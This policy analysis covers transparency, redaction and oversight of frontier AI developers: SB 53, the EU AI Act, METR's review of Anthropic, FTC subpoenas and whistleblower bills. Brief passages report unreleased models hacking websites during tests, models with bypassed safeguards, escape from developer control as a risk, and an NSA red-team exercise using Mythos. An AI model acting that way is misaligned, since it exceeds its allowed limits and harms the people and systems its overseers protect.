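In an example with invented figures, 200 outside researchers each have an independent 2% chance of finding a flaw, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 98%. If only 20 of them get clearances and each still has a 2% chance, the total falls to 33%. But cleared reviewers could examine the weights, training records and failed tests. If this raised each reviewer's chance to 10%, the 20 reviewers would find the flaw about 88% of the time. A small group with full access can therefore be nearly as likely to find a flaw as a large group with little access.

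The calculation depends on the reviewers working independently. If the project selects all 20, gives them the same briefing and can withdraw their clearances, they may all miss the same flaw or hesitate to report it. An outside body could choose some of the reviewers, and its members could be allowed to take a disagreement to Congress without the project's permission. The project could also publish general safety findings and failed methods, with any dangerous details removed, so that researchers without clearances could check the reasoning.

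## Redactions under transparency laws and in outside reviews

Some laws require AI developers to publish safety information but let them redact the sensitive parts. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places extra duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

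### What California makes public

Under California's SB-53, large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping the developer's control. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers must also post a report before they make a new frontier model available to third parties. A smaller developer's report can be little more than a product description, but a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

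Other information goes only to officials. Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All covered developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert officials if lives are in immediate danger. These reports are exempt from public records laws, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), but the office will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027. Goodwin (2025) adds that officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and national security.

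The reports on internal use could be the most valuable part of the law, because they cover models that the public may never see. But legislators will see an incident report only if officials choose to share it, and customers won't be able to learn from the anonymised summaries which company had the accident.

### Who decides what to black out

*California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

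SB 53 lets a company remove a passage on national security grounds without asking any agency, whereas under the federal classification order only an authorised official can decide that a fact is secret on those grounds. The company may know little about what would help an adversary, and it has an obvious interest in removing bad news. The duty to justify each redaction limits this somewhat, because readers who see "one test result, removed for cybersecurity reasons" at least learn that there was a test. The duty is weakest for the most sensitive facts, since a developer can shorten the justification if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

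The requirement to keep the full text has a similar weakness. It preserves evidence for a lawsuit but gives neither the public nor the emergency office a right to read what the developer removed. Only the state's attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each, or at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

Two other provisions matter when the federal government is the customer. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the government's lawful activities, and the law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. An agency and a developer could therefore use a secrecy clause to override a duty to publish, shielding each other with the state's permission. The word "strictly" should keep the exception narrow, because the contract and the law do not strictly conflict if a company can satisfy both by publishing a redacted report.

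### The European Union's approach

The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private company. If police later use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The Act also covers systems sold for both civilian and military purposes, although the armed forces remain free to use them.

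This exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers build into many products, and those rules contain no military exclusion. Developers of very capable models must test them, reduce any "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and give technical documentation on request to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. They must publish much less, mainly a summary of the training data. Many developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice, which has them publish summaries of their safety reports where needed to deal with systemic risks but lets them leave out sensitive commercial information.

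Article 78, on confidentiality, requires the officials and experts who receive this information to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security interests and classified information. They may demand only what is strictly necessary for their work. In some cases involving police or border authorities, a regulator must consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it. This requirement is weaker than a joint veto because the regulator can still disclose the information over that authority's objection.

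California thus relies more on publishing redacted documents, and the EU more on giving regulators confidential access. EU officials get better evidence because they can request the documents behind a company's summary. California's approach gives outsiders more information, and they may notice something that officials missed.

### A model with a civilian and a military version

Suppose a company sells a chatbot in California and Europe. It also adapts the underlying model for a defence ministry, which wants fewer refusals and runs its version on a closed network. During testing, the ministry's staff find that a certain kind of prompt gets detailed help making a nerve agent. The weakness comes from the underlying model, so the public chatbot has it too.

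| Question | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer report on the public version? | Yes, on its website | Yes, mainly to the AI Office |
| Does it report on the military version? | Only if the changes are substantial, and no federal contract prevents it | No, if the use is exclusively military |
| Must it tell officials about the weakness? | Probably not, unless someone is hurt | Probably, as part of its work on the underlying model's risks |
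| What could stop it? | Federal classification or a federal contract | Classification by a member state |

Under California law, what the developer can leave out of its public report depends on who the customer is. If it is the Pentagon, officials may have classified the finding, and the developer could cite federal law or the contract to omit it. If it is the French defence ministry, the exception for contracts does not apply, and redactions on national security grounds must protect the security of the United States. The developer could still cite public safety to withhold the prompt itself. In either case, it may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it would risk breaking the law if it kept telling the public that its tests had found no such weakness.

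In Europe the developer would have to address the weakness wherever it was discovered, because the public version is on the market there. But the Act leaves national security to the member states, and a ministry that had classified the finding could forbid the developer to pass it on to the AI Office, which could not request a document it did not know about.

The ministry has a good reason to hide that it uses the model and what for, but a much weaker one to hide a flaw in a product that millions of people use. The partners could separate these two parts of the finding with a contract that lets the developer fix such a flaw and report it to regulators without naming the customer. Neither law requires such a clause.

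### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Companies can also give outside reviewers more than the law requires. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The government was not a partner, so the case shows the effects of company secrecy alone.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as "employee-like". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the work lasted from August 12 to October 29, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about fifteen interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, competitively sensitive training data, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models themselves.

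METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, also with considerable uncertainty.

The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. METR's main analysis found that this composite had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone who saw only these numbers could believe that progress had hardly sped up. The case for "about twice" depends heavily on non-public evidence that METR saw.

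Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment reports that the company let the reviewers share their broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that the redactions removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that they also removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

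Anthropic's reason is serious. If the evidence shows which training methods work best, publishing it could speed up the race that worries METR. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would redact if safety were its only concern. The reason should also weaken over time, since a method no longer needs protection once rivals have discovered it themselves. Anthropic has not announced a date for releasing any of the evidence.

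Nobody has claimed that METR's evidence is classified, as the government does with its records on trusted partners, so Anthropic could publish it tomorrow.

SB 53 would probably not have revealed this evidence. Faster research is not a critical safety incident, and the law's reports on internal use are confidential summaries that the company writes itself.

### The August risk report

METR also used its access to check a claim Anthropic had already made publicly. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two.

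Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

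The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But an estimate that uncertain could easily fall on either side of 2, the line that determined whether the company's own policy treated the situation as dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing the week the review appeared that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. She interpreted METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it.

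METR found this problem because it could compare the two versions. A reader of only the public report would have had no reason to question the sentence. The 1.97 figure was published even though Anthropic had the right to redact it, which is some evidence that the company was not simply removing whatever embarrassed it.

### What readers can learn from a redacted review

METR's agreement with Anthropic let METR disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted parts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures go beyond SB 53, which requires a developer to describe a redaction but not to say how much the conclusion depends on it. They also let readers compare reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta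 and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore rely more on the evidence in that report than on the evidence in the November assessment.

Readers may know that evidence exists and still be unable to assess it. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, so she too had to trust her colleagues on the central question.

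Readers can put more trust in a reviewer's agreement when the reviewer is free to publish disagreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five company risk reports is seriously flawed, and that a reviewer criticises 90% of the flawed reports and 20% of the sound ones. If the reviewer can publish every criticism, a report with no published criticism has only a 3% chance of being flawed. If the company suppresses half of all criticism, that chance rises to 13%. If it suppresses all criticism, the chance is 20%, the same as for any report, so readers learn nothing from the absence of criticism.

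METR has used this right more than once. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. But the terms vary by project. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved it. METR could presumably have refused to approve a misleading version, but readers cannot see what changed.

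Even an unrestricted right to disagree is of limited use when the evidence is secret. If METR and Anthropic disagreed about a redacted chart, outsiders would have to decide whom to believe by reputation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also notes that it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its February report. A reviewer can therefore accept a company's conclusion without having considered whether the evidence for it needed to be secret.

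The reviewer's independence also depends on who pays. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although the company gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR is well funded, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments over six months, announced in August 2026. Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators go beyond payment and also rule out holding shares in the company.

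Reviewers depend on companies for access as well as money. METR cannot repeat its assessment unless Anthropic gives it access again, and Anthropic is working with other evaluators it could use instead. This puts METR under the same pressure that discourages a contractor from criticising an agency. METR's public criticism of the February and August reports suggests that it has resisted the pressure so far, but does not show what it would do if its access were in danger, or whether a less well-funded reviewer would be as frank.

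A second reader who does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill could check the evidence and METR's use of it. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and the company refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted on Anthropic's behalf that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

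Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons for not publishing the material do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. His distinction is sound, because Anthropic's stated worry is about rival developers, and they would not benefit if the committee kept the document private. Anthropic could reasonably fear a leak, since every extra reader adds some risk, but it could reduce that risk by letting the members and a technical adviser read the assessment in a secure room without giving them a copy.

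## Congress, investigators and whistleblowers

Byrne's committee has little power to force a Californian company to hand over documents, but committees of the US Congress can subpoena them, and a company cannot refuse merely because a document contains trade secrets. FOIA's exemptions do not entitle agencies to withhold records from Congress either. Inspectors general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a project's own employees may also lawfully see information that the public cannot, but most of them see far more of one partner than the other.

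### What congressional committees can demand

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, although their staff do. The law requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities, and the armed services committees oversee the military. In practice, officials decide what to share in briefings. If a committee subpoenas more information, the president can claim executive privilege, and the dispute may continue after that Congress ends.

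Committees have more power over companies, since an executive who defies a valid subpoena can face prosecution. But the majority party normally controls subpoenas, so Khanna and Blumenthal, as senior members of the minority, could do little more than write letters in 2026. Democrats will take the majority in January 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), and could then follow some of those letters with subpoenas.

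In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. They discussed both what their newest models could mean for the security of critical infrastructure and the White House's accusation that China was copying American models. OpenAI said it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week.

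The staff learned about Anthropic's Mythos while the company was still keeping it from the public. A committee aide called the briefings "proactive engagement with these companies", but a briefing gives a committee less to check later than documents would. Because these briefings were classified, staff could not publicly repeat any classified material they heard, even if it mainly embarrassed a developer. The classification may have had a good reason, such as intelligence about China, but it could also have shielded the companies.

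Another briefing that month, on models whose safeguards had been bypassed, had a more visible effect because members talked about it afterwards. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he had seen was "very scary" and that the models needed guardrails. His colleague Andy Ogles said Congress was "light years behind".

### Senator Warner and the test on NSA systems

A member of Congress can sometimes reveal a secret without risking prison, because the Constitution protects what members say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the public record.

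On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued at a hearing for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. In support, he said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him privately that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks.

The Economist quoted the remark a few days later, and social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. NSA staff had used Mythos to attack the agency's own systems in an authorised "red team" exercise, which is meant to find weaknesses, and there had been no outside attack. On June 21 Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said he should have added caveats, because the result surely depended on using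 Mythos with other tools under particular conditions. He then passed on an American official's view that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The official also said the NSA's red teams had since lost access to Mythos, according to Defense One (2026).

Warner's account seems to have been basically true. The exercise took place, and the official confirmed that Rudd had used the phrase "hours, not weeks". But without the context, a reader could easily conclude that Mythos had attacked the NSA by itself, or that any customer could do the same. The exercise still supports Warner's argument, because a model that speeds up skilled testers could also speed up skilled criminals, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous without skilled users.

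The missing details led to another error. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* dated the test to June 11 and suggested that it explained the export controls the government imposed on Anthropic the next day. But IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* and Straight Arrow give June 11 as the date of Warner's remark, so the test was probably earlier. The test and the export controls may still be connected, but the dates are not evidence that they are.

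Outsiders cannot fully check the correction either. The NSA has not described the results, and the unnamed official had a reason to play down any weakness in classified networks. The agency could have confirmed that the exercise was authorised and said roughly how much of the work its own staff did. An adversary would have learned little from this, since Warner had already revealed the most sensitive part.

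### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates a government department from the inside. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general can see their department's records, including classified ones, and can subpoena documents from its contractors. This makes them the overseers best placed to examine both partners. For example, the Pentagon's inspector general could read the redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's agreement and compare it with the company's monitoring records.

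The defence secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, but has to tell Congress. Inspectors general can only recommend changes, and their jobs are not secure. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

In December 2025, the Pentagon's acting inspector general published a report criticizing Hegseth's use of Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss planned airstrikes in Yemen. The office was evidently still willing to find fault with the head of its own department. But Hegseth declined to be interviewed, and investigators had to rely partly on messages that a magazine had published. The case did not involve a supplier's trade secrets, so it is weak evidence of how hard the office would press an AI company.

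### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It has no authority over the Pentagon or the NSA, and its staff can see classified records only if the responsible agency lets them. But it can demand documents and testimony from companies and ask a judge to enforce the demand. A company cannot refuse because the material contains trade secrets, though the law generally forbids the FTC to publish them.

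On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Unreleased models had already hacked websites during tests. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, which were part of an investigation that began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

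The FTC investigated even though other parts of the government had come to rely on both companies. OpenAI had an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. The NSA was using Mythos by April, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), and Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

However, an investigator can be independent of the agency that buys a model and still depend on the president. The FTC had close ties to the White House. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which had just ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately. Anthropic had warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but it named only Anthropic.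 The investigation may still be a sincere response to serious incidents, and the similar demand to OpenAI supports that view.

The FTC's legal mandate also limits what it can examine. Exaggerating safeguards to the public could count as deception by a developer, but a fault in a version that only the military uses would probably fall outside consumer protection law. The FTC normally keeps its evidence confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency sues or settles.

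### Where a contractor's employee can turn

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has a clearance and works on a model for the Pentagon. She finds that a safeguard the contract requires does not work. Federal law protects employees of defence contractors from retaliation if they report a violation of law related to a contract, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She can report it to:

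- a manager at her company who is responsible for investigating misconduct
- a Pentagon official who oversees the contract
- an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a member of Congress or a committee

The law gives her no new right to disclose classified information. If her report contains any, the recipient must be authorized to receive it, and she must send it through a secure channel. The inspector general is usually the safest choice. She could also tell a committee there is a problem without giving classified details, and let its cleared staff arrange a secure meeting.

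If she works for an intelligence agency such as the NSA, a separate law applies, and she may report to fewer people. They include the agency's leaders, its inspector general, the director of national intelligence and the intelligence committees. If she reports an "urgent concern", the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to the committees. She generally cannot sue over retaliation, because the law leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

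Neither law protects a whistleblower who gives classified information to a journalist, an outside researcher or a colleague without clearance. Even if she uses the approved channels, she might first have to prove that the contractor law covers her, because it refers to contracts and grants and the Pentagon made its 2025 awards as "other transactions". Officials are not allowed to revoke her clearance as punishment, but judges rarely question clearance decisions, and she cannot do her job without a clearance.

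Many other whistleblower laws cover only illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she disputes.

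California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law covers. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own duties might not be protected.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

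The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal a frontier model, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger need not involve anything illegal.

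An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, compensation, and double her lost pay. A company could not use an employment contract or an arbitration clause to take away these rights.

The bill would help whistleblowers less with classified work. It protects only "lawful" acts and does not mention classified information, so the existing limits on who may receive it would still apply. The bill also does not name inspectors general among the recipients of protected disclosures, although some might count as law enforcement.

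Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. The Senate sent it to its health, education, labour and pensions committee the same day and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the health committee's chair to support it. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described the federal protections as proposals.

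### Civilian oversight under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a new under secretary of commerce responsible for overseeing frontier developers. Like SB 53, it would let developers redact their safety reports to protect trade secrets or national security. But developers would have to send the under secretary an unredacted copy, so at least one official could check whether a redaction was justified.

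Under the bill, a developer that supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can delay its public report until it first supplies the model without those obligations. It must still send the report to the under secretary by the time the secret deployment begins. A civilian official would therefore learn about the risks of a military model even if the report were never published.

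The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The public would get a redacted copy, and federal or state officials could challenge excessive redactions.

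The bill would reveal much less about the government's side of these partnerships. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and its reporting rules give the under secretary no power to demand an agency's own classified test results. It also exempts the verifiers' reports from FOIA.

One provision could limit informal pressure on developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to give reasons and send each order to Congress. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. If the NSA holds back models because of such a risk, as VandeHei's report suggests it might, it would have to persuade the secretary to issue an order. Officials might still avoid the rule by citing another reason, such as export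 control.

Officials could stop the new office from publishing, as they did with CAISI, which is in the same department. The secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the sponsors' summary describes no dedicated budget or staff beyond fees for registering developers. One critique makes the same complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The bill would also stop states from adding similar rules, so a weak federal office could leave the public with less information than SB 53 provides.

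According to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), the bill's sponsors had included whistleblower protections in an earlier draft. The summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. Anyone could report a critical safety incident to the under secretary confidentially, but an employee whose boss found out would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### Outside assessors for the NSA's tests

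The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the June executive order but changing how officials carry it out. It objects mainly that the NSA director both helps set the classified threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres have secure buildings, experts and experience with AI, and do not depend on developers for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decisions. The Federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and resources.

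The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Pentagon funds much of their work, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the centres might hesitate to criticise the agency's tests. If they also sent their findings to the intelligence committees, officials would find it harder to ignore criticism.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models. NIST could do this quickly, and the criteria would let a hospital or power company work out whether it qualified.

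### What each reform would open, and at what cost

Mutual shielding has two halves, the company's secrecy and the government's, and most of these reforms would open only one.

| Reform | Whose secrecy it would open, and to whom | Cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | The company's, to regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Low, though a recipient could leak technical details |
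| Unredacted reports under the FRONTIER Act | The company's, to the Commerce Department | Moderate, because one office would hold many developers' secrets and attract spies |
| Licensed verifiers | The company's, to outside experts | Moderate, but lower if they read sensitive files on the developer's premises |
| Emergency orders | The government's, to Congress | Low, if the orders leave out methods of attack |
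| Research centres as assessors | The government's, to cleared experts | Low, because the centres already handle secret work |
| Published criteria for trusted partners | The government's, to the public | Very low, because the criteria would name no company |

None of them would reveal much about how an agency uses a model after buying it. Inspectors general and congressional committees already have the power to investigate this, but they need the will to do so and staff who understand the technology.

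The two bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending before the House energy and commerce committee. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills that month, while company leaders signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. Warner promised to keep pushing an AI safety bill of his own after a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The new majority may be more receptive, but supporters will have to reintroduce the bills, and Trump could veto them.
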